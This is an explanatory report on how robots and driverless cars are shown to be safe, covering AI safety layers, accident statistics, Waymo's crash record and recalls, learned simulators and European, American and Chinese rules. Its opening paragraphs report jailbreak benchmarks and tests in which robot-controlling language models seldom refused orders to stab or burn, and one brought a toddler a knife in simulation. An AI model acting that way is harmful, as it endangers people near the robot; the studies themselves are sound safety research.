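Timing limits how much protection this can give. In tests of finding the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, ER 2 was 91.3% accurate and was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. If a stop command came that late, a robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel another 1.9 metres. A reasoning model is therefore a poor substitute for a fast filter near people, although it may detect much earlier that a task is likely to bring the robot close to them.

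Users may also use prompts to bypass the model's precautions. On 10 November, Google released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open benchmark of resistance to such attempts, together with its newer action model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the action model as more dexterous, reliable and safe. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 99.5% resistance for the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who tried 200 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

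Other tests suggest that models are much less careful when controlling a robot than in conversation. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which models control a pair of robot arms and are told to perform five dangerous actions. In one, a knife lies next to a loaf of bread and a baby doll, and the instruction is to stab whatever isn't the bread. The paper compares the models' refusals in text, in simulation and on the real robot. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials on the real robot with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2. Twenty of these came from one model refusing one task. A trial without a refusal doesn't always end in harm, because the robot may fail at the task, but such failures can't be relied on for safety.

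Models may also fail to recognise the danger. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models almost always behaved well when the situations were described in text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these aren't rates to expect in real homes, but they are strong evidence that a good score on written questions doesn't carry over to a robot.

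Separate checks on the reasoning model seem to help. *LEASH* (2026) adds three gates, all run by a decision model that sees the scene. One reviews the task, one reviews each action, and one reviews every step that the robot can't undo. The tests covered 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, some with malicious instructions or hazards that appeared during the work. With the gates, four planners caused no harm on the physical robot. If each planner attempted each physical task once, a planner that causes harm in a tenth of such tasks would still have a 25% chance of getting through all 13 without harm. The gates are also learned models, so researchers have to measure their reliability too.

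### Why a benchmark score is not a guarantee

A benchmark score is the share of test cases in which a system behaved well. If a reasoning model stops the robot in 990 of 1,000 test scenes, it will probably do so in about 99% of similar scenes. An engineer can't tell from the score in which of those scenes the model will fail, or what will happen in a scene unlike those in the test.

The barrier condition makes a claim about every state, including those that nobody has tried:

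if h ≥ 0 at the start and the assumptions hold, then h ≥ 0 at all later times

Raising the score from 99% to 99.9% doesn't make it a claim of this kind. The difference matters most when an attacker, or a planner that favours overrated actions, is searching for the exceptions. For example, Balogh and Jelasity's chess models almost always made legal moves in ordinary games, but not against an opponent that looked for their weaknesses.

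A guarantee still leaves something to measure. If the proof is correct, a collision can happen only when an assumption fails, so

P(collision) ≤ P(perception fails) + P(model of motion fails)

Suppose the scanner misses a person in 1 of 100,000 encounters and the brakes are weaker than assumed in 1 of 200,000. The filter then allows at most 1.5 collisions per 100,000 encounters, however badly the policy behaves. Engineers have to establish these two failure rates, but they can test scanners and brakes without testing every task the robot might perform, and the rates stay valid when a developer updates the policy.

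Nobody has a similar formula for the reasoning layer, because it would need an exact definition of a harmful instruction. Google DeepMind is itself cautious about relying on that layer. It describes its models' ability to stop when people approach as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the robotics models for work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

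## How much evidence does it take to show that serious accidents are rare?

Even with a proof for a safety filter, engineers still have to measure failure rates, such as how often a scanner misses a person. Serious failures should be so rare that most tests produce none, so a short test without one is weak evidence of safety. American drivers cover about 90 million miles for each death on the road. A driverless fleet ten times as deadly would still have a 90% chance of driving its first million miles without killing anyone.

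### The 3/N rule

Suppose a fleet causes an average of λ deaths per mile, and the deaths are independent of each other. The probability that it drives N miles without a death is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λN)

If the fleet should have caused one death by now (λN = 1), it still has a 37% chance of a clean record. If it should have caused three, the chance is only 5%. After N miles without a death, statisticians can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above

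−ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N

This means that a fleet with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a good record, not that the fleet has a 95% chance of being safe. The rule works for any unit. To show that a scanner misses a person in at most 1 of 100,000 encounters, engineers need about 300,000 encounters without a miss.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

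Any death along the way increases the distance. The same kind of calculation gives:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

### Showing an improvement

A fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers will kill people almost as often as they do, so it has to drive much further before the difference stands out from chance. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the fleet's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance is

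N = λ₁ × ( (1.645 + z) / (λ₀ − λ₁) )²

The number 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and z depends on the desired chance that the test succeeds. It is 0 for a 50% chance and 0.84 for an 80% chance. By this formula, testing a fleet that causes 20% fewer deaths requires 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of success and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the fleet causes only 5% fewer deaths, an 80% chance of success requires 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and also need other methods.

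Fewer miles are needed if driverless cars are much safer than people. After about 580 million miles, a fleet that caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have a good chance of showing that it was safer. Injuries are also easier to study than deaths because they are far more common. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 161 million miles are enough to detect a 20% improvement.

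In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car drives on public roads, and test miles add to the confidence those precautions provide. Suppose a design causes either 0.2 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles, and earlier evidence makes the lower rate 90% likely. After 100 million miles without a death, the lower rate is 98% likely. If the earlier evidence had left the two rates equally likely, the same miles would make the lower rate only 86% likely. The researcher agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove, because the result depends heavily on the confidence engineers can justify before the road tests.

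### Waymo's record

Waymo has the largest public record of driverless safety in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
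|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The smallest reduction in injury crashes between vehicles was 48%, for rear-end crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases where another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

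The figure for serious crashes is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could easily have made the count of three somewhat lower or higher, but if the estimate for human drivers is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious crashes than average drivers would have had on the same streets.

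Critics can question several choices behind the comparison:

- The human figure includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive person.
- Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for the other two rows of the table.
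- Waymo's cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is equally large.
- The comparison includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo. If two drivers collide while swerving around a stopped Waymo, their crash doesn't count.
- Waymo weights the human rate by where its cars drive, but not by time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

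None of these seems large enough to explain a reduction of 80% or more. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to other limits, including the cars' restriction to urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. The data come from places with little snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways.

Outsiders can check Waymo's safety record because the crash reports are public and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. The reinsurance company Swiss Re found that over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent car models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on this research, so the study is less independent than one by a regulator would be.

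Crash rates can't show whether a car was driven carefully enough in a particular crash. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, opened an investigation. In Waymo's data, this is one pedestrian injury. To judge the car's driving, investigators need to answer a counterfactual question about whether a careful person would have driven more slowly past a school at drop-off time.

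### Can anyone judge fatalities yet?

At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would have been just short of the 275 million miles that the 3/N rule requires. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it combines deaths with serious injuries. The combined figure is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that deaths have fallen by as much, because a system that prevented nearly all moderate crashes and none of the worst could still have a very good combined figure.

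A single death can also greatly increase the distance required. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's comparison counts other crashes regardless of fault. If a comparison counts fatal crashes the same way, one such death raises the required distance from 275 to 435 million miles.

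Waymo may still have an answer fairly soon. Its total mileage grew by about 50 million between March and June. At that pace, it would reach 580 million miles by the end of 2027, or sooner if its fleet grows as planned.

### What a software update does to old evidence

The 3/N rule assumes that the death rate stays the same over all N miles, but a software update can change it. At 50 million miles a quarter, a release that Waymo uses for two months covers about 33 million miles. If nobody dies, those miles show only that the release causes fewer than about 9 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than eight times the human rate.

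Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. Pooling is common in car safety research, but it can hide a bad update. Suppose a new release drove the last 30 million of the 271 million miles and doubled the rate of injury crashes. The pooled reduction would fall only from 82% to 80%. Waymo therefore doesn't use the pooled record to approve a release. It tests each release against set criteria and relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

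Miles driven before a software change still have some value, since most of the software usually stays the same. To rely on them, engineers have to argue that the change didn't affect the behaviour they care about, which can be harder than it looks.

Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These caused no known problem with school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 improved the software's predictions of what other road users intend to do. Because the features used the new predictions incorrectly, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

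*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) describes an investigation prompted by media reports. Crash statistics could not have revealed the fault, because there had been no crash. Given how many miles the vehicles had driven, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote employee the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. So Waymo also has to measure how often its remote staff give wrong answers.

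On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that, by the agency's count, most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, but the total is not public. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The fact that most incidents came after the update is, on its own, weak evidence that the update failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, so most incidents could have come later even if they had become much rarer per mile.

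### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's other major problem in 2026 arose on freeways, which its crash comparison leaves out. In June, NHTSA announced a recall because the cars could enter closed construction zones and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on an update, then resumed.

Waymo's cars had eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. For now, the remedy is to remove freeways from the cars' operational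 design domain.

None of the eleven incidents caused a collision, but by the same reasoning as in the 3/N rule, each incident of this kind could still have had up to a 24% chance of causing one. The regulator therefore had good reason not to wait for a collision. Violations like these happen much more often than crashes, so counting the right kind of violation can reveal a problem long before anyone is hurt.

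### Humanoids have no agreed mile

Driverless cars have an obvious unit of exposure. For humanoids, researchers could count hours switched on, tasks, objects moved or hours with a person within reach, and these can give very different results. Suppose a robot works for 1,000 hours without injuring anyone, but people are within reach for only 10 of those hours. The 3/N rule gives an upper limit of 3 injuries per 1,000 working hours, but 3 per 10 hours near people.

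The number of totes Digit has moved and the number of metal parts Figure's robots have handled don't measure how often those robots could have hurt someone. Moving 100,000 totes inside a fence, for example, provides almost no evidence about what a robot would do in a kitchen.

There is no obvious human benchmark either. Employers record how many injuries workers suffer per hour worked, but a robot's safety depends on how often it injures people. For a home robot, the closest comparison might be a human carer or cleaner, and it isn't clear that anyone has counted the injuries they cause.

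Even with an agreed unit, the hours would accumulate slowly. If regulators allowed one serious injury per 10 million hours near people, showing that a robot meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a serious injury. If GXO deployed all 1,000 of its planned Apollo robots, and each spent 5,000 hours a year near people, reaching that total would take six years. The developer could not significantly change the software during that time.

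### Can learned simulators supply the missing miles?

A simulator can generate dangerous situations that a real fleet rarely meets, and nobody gets hurt when the car or robot fails in simulation. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3. The Waymo model generates camera images and laser-scanner readings, and engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout or the weather. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an encounter with an elephant.

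Such scenes are useful because engineers can calculate the overall risk from its parts:

P(accident) = Σₛ P(s) × P(accident | s)

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car once in every million miles. If the simulated car hits the child in 2% of 10,000 variations, this situation adds 2 accidents per 100 million miles. Engineers can make that estimate without driving 100 million miles, but it is only as accurate as their figure for how often children run out and their simulation of how children move. Adding up the estimates for every simulated situation gives a total accident rate, which leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate.

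Waymo has used simulation to study deaths in this way, by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replacing one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars avoid typical human errors. However, human crashes don't include the errors that only a driverless car would make, such as driving away from a school bus to avoid blocking it.

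A powerful simulator also didn't prevent Waymo's later recalls. In May, three months after introducing the Waymo World Model, Waymo recalled cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It is unclear whether Waymo had simulated such lanes beforehand, so the fault may have been in the choice of tests rather than the simulator.

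Robot developers mostly use learned simulators to compare policies. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team adapted the video generator Veo, also from Google DeepMind, to accept robot actions and show the same scene from several cameras. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the team tested eight versions of a policy in this simulator and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The simulator correctly predicted which versions would do better, including in scenes with new objects or backgrounds. The team also used it to search for unsafe behaviour. Runway has reported a correlation of 0.95 between results in its own learned simulator and those in the real world.

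### Why a good ranking can miss a rare failure

A correlation measures whether policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality. The following invented results have a correlation above 0.99:

| Policy | Success in reality | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% |
| B | 55% | 62% |
| C | 70% | 74% |
| D | 80% | 83% |
| E | 90% | 92% |

The simulator ranks all five policies correctly but overestimates each one's score, as the models in Shang and colleagues' tests did. Suppose policy E crushes somebody's finger once in 10,000 attempts, and the simulator never shows this. Correcting the simulator would lower E's score by 0.01 percentage points. The ranking would stay the same, and the correlation would barely change.

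The number of policies matters too. With eight policies, a measured correlation of 0.95 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.74 and 0.99.

The real trials used to check a simulator are usually too few to reveal rare injuries. If 1,600 trials produce no injury, the true rate could still be about 1 in 530. Engineers can easily run 30,000 simulated attempts, which gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. But this works only if the simulator produces the failure as often as reality does. In MiraBench, one video model showed a failure in only 12.8% of the cases where the robot should have failed. If a simulator underrepresented crushed fingers to the same degree, an injury that really occurs once in 10,000 attempts would appear only once in about 78,000.

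### Shared blind spots

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between behaviour in simulation and behaviour in the physical world. It is especially hard to notice when developers train the policy and the simulator on the same recordings.

Suppose a warehouse contains 100 kinds of hazard. The policy handles 10 of them badly, and the simulator cannot generate 10 of them. If these weaknesses are unrelated, the simulator will on average miss one of the policy's 10 problems. But if both learned from recordings that lacked the same 10 hazards, the simulator may miss all 10. For example, if no recording shows a worker kneeling behind a pallet, the policy may fail to recognise a kneeling worker and the simulator may never generate one. The robot will then have an excellent safety record in simulation, and more simulated hours will make it look safer without testing it on the missing hazards.

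Developers can reduce this overlap by training the simulator on other data, including recordings from accidents, failed attempts and different robots. They can also add some hazards to the scenes by hand, or repeat important tests in a physics simulator that uses explicit equations. A physics simulator also has errors, such as wrong friction values, but they are less likely to match the policy's. Developers who use a vision-language model to score the simulated videos should check that model too, since it may overlook the same things.

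### How to validate a simulator

Engineers can start by testing the simulator against real recordings. They give it the starting scene and the actions the robot took, then compare its prediction with what happened. The recordings should include failures and unusual actions, because a simulator can predict ordinary recordings well even if it ignores the robot's actions.

A harder test is whether the simulator would have revealed a known fault. Waymo could run its release of 20 August 2025 through many simulated encounters with school buses, check whether the car drives on too early, and then repeat the test with the corrected release. For the test to be fair, engineers have to keep records of the incidents out of the simulator's training data and choose the scenes as they would have before anyone knew about the fault.

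For dangers that haven't occurred yet, engineers can stage a few of the simulated scenes with dummies or soft objects, some where the simulator predicts an accident and some where it doesn't. If they stage only the predicted accidents, they will find the simulator's false alarms but not the hazards it misses.

Engineers can also run the same policy from the same starting scenes in simulation and in reality, then use these pairs to correct the simulator's average error:

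estimated success = simulated success + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 96% of 10,000 simulated attempts. In 200 paired attempts, it succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and 90% in reality. Subtracting that 5-point gap from 96% gives a corrected estimate of 91%.

This works well for common failures, but the 3/N rule applies to the pairs too. If simulation and reality agree in all 200 pairs, they could still disagree in up to 1.5% of attempts. To show directly that the simulator misses an injury in fewer than 1 of 10,000 attempts, engineers would need about 30,000 pairs without such a miss. With that many real attempts, they could have measured the robot's injury rate without a simulator. The pairs might save work later if the same simulator could test many new policies. But a new policy may grip objects in ways that earlier ones did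 not, and the old pairs would provide little evidence of how well the simulator predicts those grips.

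## Which laws and standards apply, and what do they leave open?

Suppose a company plans to sell a walking humanoid to a warehouse near Lyon in spring 2027, and the same model to households two years later. It builds the robot itself but buys the learned policy from another developer. European law requires the company to identify the hazards, reduce them and document how it did so, but sets no maximum accident rate. Whether anyone outside the company must check this work depends mainly on whether machine learning performs a safety function.

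### The Machinery Regulation

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The manufacturer must assess the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must remove hazards through design where possible, add protective measures where that is impossible, and rely on warnings only for the risks that remain. It then compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the robot.

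Several requirements address learning and autonomy directly:

- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" may not act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.
- Such a machine must record the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems and retain the data for a year. A log of safety software versions must go back five years.
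- An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed, protected area, detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby, or do both.
- Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop the machine remotely, and it may not operate while this function is off.

A humanoid also has difficulty meeting the requirement that a power failure must not create a hazard, because a walking robot falls over when it loses power. If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the manufacturer has to come as close as it can. It could, for example, add a backup battery or keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them. It would have to justify its choice in the risk assessment, and another manufacturer might reasonably choose differently.

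### When an independent body has to check the robot

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but for six categories they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Two of these categories cover safety components and built-in systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have at least partly "self-evolving" behaviour.

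The company can therefore avoid this assessment through its choice of design. A notified body must assess a self-evolving neural network that detects people and stops the robot. But no notified body has to examine the policy if an ordinary laser scanner and safety controller do that job, even though the policy still controls how the arms move. This gives manufacturers a good reason to put a verifiable filter below a policy they can't verify. However, the scanner won't stop the policy from leaving a heavy tote at the edge of a high shelf, where it may fall on somebody after the robot has gone.

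The meaning of "self-evolving" is also unclear, because the regulation doesn't define it. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that most networks stop changing once they are in use. On a narrow reading, a network with frozen parameters does not evolve, so even a person detector built with machine learning would not need this assessment. Intertek favours a broader reading, which includes systems that learned before deployment and can adapt their behaviour based on that learning. The company would gain business from the broader reading, but the narrow one would exempt most of the networks that robots use today.

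The European Commission is writing a guide to the Machinery Regulation that should help, though it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission had released four chapters by November 2026, including one on cybersecurity. The editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions and were still finishing the text about autonomous mobile machines.

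### What the AI Act still requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains further requirements for high-risk systems, on matters such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these requirements and stopped applying them directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The dates are now:

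| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses that it lists itself, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Its requirements for AI in other regulated products, and by this date the new AI requirements for machinery |

A humanoid that reaches the warehouse in spring 2027 will therefore have to meet the machinery requirements, but not yet the additional ones for AI. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

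The AI Act generally counts AI in a product as high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment for its health and safety risks. Both laws therefore depend on the same undefined term. If the company leaves all safety functions to conventional components, its policy probably won't need a notified body now or have to meet the AI requirements in 2028.

### Standards for a robot that has to balance

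The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to be stable enough not to fall, but does not specify how to test this. Engineers find such details in standards, which are voluntary. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The Robot Report's *Are suppliers ready for new robot safety standards?* (2026) calls the new ISO 10218 mandatory for CE-marked products. This overstates its legal force, because a manufacturer may show conformity in another way, though this usually takes more work.

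The company will have trouble finding a standard that fits. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), known as ISO 10218-1, covers industrial robots. When BSI, the British standards body, presented the proposal for a new standard, it said that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. A parallel ISO draft for other industrial mobile robots also excludes balancing robots.

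The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It will not cover robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A second part will deal with integrating dynamically stable robots into a workplace. The new edition of ISO 13482 is closer to publication, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists it as a final draft.

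| Standard | Status in 2026 | Fits the warehouse humanoid? | Fits the home humanoid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Published in February 2025 | Partly | No |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June, unpublished in September | Yes | No |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition in force, new edition awaiting final approval in September | No | Yes |

Five relevant ISO texts were unpublished in September, according to a buyers' guide described in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). Buyers currently bear the risk of injury and damage when a humanoid falls, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026). Research has done little to fill the gap. Sárosi found that studies of humanoid safety dealt with standards less often than physical safety and were slow to take up the key standards.

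### The same robot in a home

When the company starts selling the robot to households, it has to switch standards even if the robot stays the same. The robot's intended use now includes rooms with children, pets and stairs, and the company must provide essential safety information on paper. Foreseeable misuse might include a child climbing onto the robot's back.

A humanoid sold for home use may fall outside the Machinery Regulation altogether. The European Union excludes household appliances for domestic use from the regulation if they fall under its rules for electrical or radio equipment, and the regulation does not define a household appliance. If authorities applied this exclusion to humanoids, the provisions on self-evolving behaviour would protect trained staff who work near one in a warehouse, but not small children who live with one at home. Its manufacturer would still have to comply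 with the EU's general product safety law, which has no specific requirements for robots.

### Driverless cars and the assurance case

Carmakers have more mature standards. ISO 26262 covers harm caused by faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even when nothing is broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including how to specify and check training data.

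UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to write an assurance case, which is another name for a safety case. For the warehouse humanoid, part of it might look like this:

- **Claim:** The robot seriously injures someone at most once in 10 million hours near people.
- **Argument:** Serious injuries can result from collisions, falls or dropped loads, and each of these is rare enough.
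- **Evidence on collisions:** The scanner detected a person in all of 300,000 test encounters, and the brakes met their specification on dry and wet floors.
- **Assumption:** The encounters in the test resemble those in the warehouse.

A reviewer can now look for mistakes. The argument leaves out misunderstood instructions, such as an order to clear an aisle that leads the robot to remove a safety barrier. The assumption fails if no one knelt behind a pallet during the test. UL 4600 lists many hazards and common errors that the developer must consider, but it sets no acceptable accident rate. The developer writes the safety case and chooses the evidence, so the case is worth little unless someone independent tries to refute it.

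Most European countries approve a car model before anyone can sell it. They apply UN regulations, including No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping on motorways since 2021. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, drafted for adoption in 2026, combines a safety case, audits of the manufacturer, tests, and monitoring on the road.

The United States has no such approval. Manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well software drives. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of automated cars, and it can investigate defects and demand recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, which is how California could bar Waymo from its freeways.

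### Security and ethics rules in the United States and China

The most important recent American rule for humanoids is a security measure. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of technologies that pose an unacceptable risk. New models of these robots can no longer get the authorisation they generally need for sale in the United States. Officials fear that foreign actors could use them to spy, collect sensitive data or interfere with machines remotely, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026).

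The restriction applies to connected ground robots above about 2 kg that have environmental sensors and navigation software. For a robot to count as American, 65% of its component costs must be domestic, and the FCC plans to raise this to 75% in 2029. Federal purchases are exempt, and companies can apply for a waiver. The rule is somewhat relevant to physical safety because remote interference could cause an accident. But it can exclude foreign humanoids whether or not they have hurt anyone, and it doesn't address American humanoids that repeatedly fall on people.

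China is planning rules on accidents, security and ethics together. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists their subjects. The standards on electrical safety, mechanical safety and chargers mainly concern accidents, while those on cryptography and sensitive personal data concern security and privacy. A standard on data recording could help accident investigators.

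The ethics standard would require a humanoid to keep indicating that it is a robot and to have a button that turns off its emotional mode. It would also ban designs that encourage emotional dependence (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). Each robot would carry an identifier that nobody can alter, so that authorities can trace who is responsible for an incident. The consultation, from 3 to 9 December, covers the plan to write these standards, so the details may change. The ministry had already proposed in August to develop at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028 (Xinhua, 2026, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*).

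### Robots without a fixed job

Machinery law depends on the manufacturer knowing what its machine is for. European Union law defines machinery as parts joined "for a specific application", and the risk assessment starts from the machine's intended use. A company that advertises a humanoid robot for any chore cannot list every hazard in advance, because it cannot foresee every chore that users will give the robot.

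The company could declare a narrow use, such as moving totes of up to 15 kg across flat, dry floors. That would work much like a car's operational design domain, but the customer would be paying for abilities it isn't supposed to use. Or the company could try to sell the robot as partly completed machinery, a category for products that cannot perform a specific application by themselves. An integrator would then assess the finished application and put the CE mark on it. This makes sense for a robot arm that welds car doors, but a humanoid's integrator may know the warehouse well and still have little idea how the robot's policy will behave there. A household has no integrator.

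### Updates after certification

Someone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the modified machine's conformity. But the definition is narrow. A change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also make certain extra protection necessary, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable.

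Suppose the company sends out a planned update that makes the robot faster but causes it to drop twice as many totes. The update increases a risk, but it doesn't count as a substantial modification because the manufacturer planned it. The company must still keep its robots in conformity and correct any that are not, but the definition doesn't require anyone to repeat the assessment before the update reaches the warehouse. Waymo's school-bus fault began with a release that improved the car's predictions, so a manufacturer can't safely assume that a better model needs less testing. The version log will help investigators find the faulty update, but only after something has gone wrong.

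### A policy from another company

The company that sells the robot under its own name is responsible for all of it, including the policy it bought. The policy's supplier has its own duties under the Machinery Regulation if it sells, as a separate product, software that performs a safety function. An ordinary policy for moving totes does not perform a safety function.

To assess the policy, the robot maker needs to know what the training data contained and where the policy tends to fail. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on such information and on technical access. However, this article is not among those that the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for companies that build on them, but it isn't clear that a policy that only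 moves robots counts as a general-purpose model. A robot maker may therefore have to negotiate for the information, and a small one may not get it. Suppliers can also disclaim risky uses, as Google DeepMind does for its robotics models.

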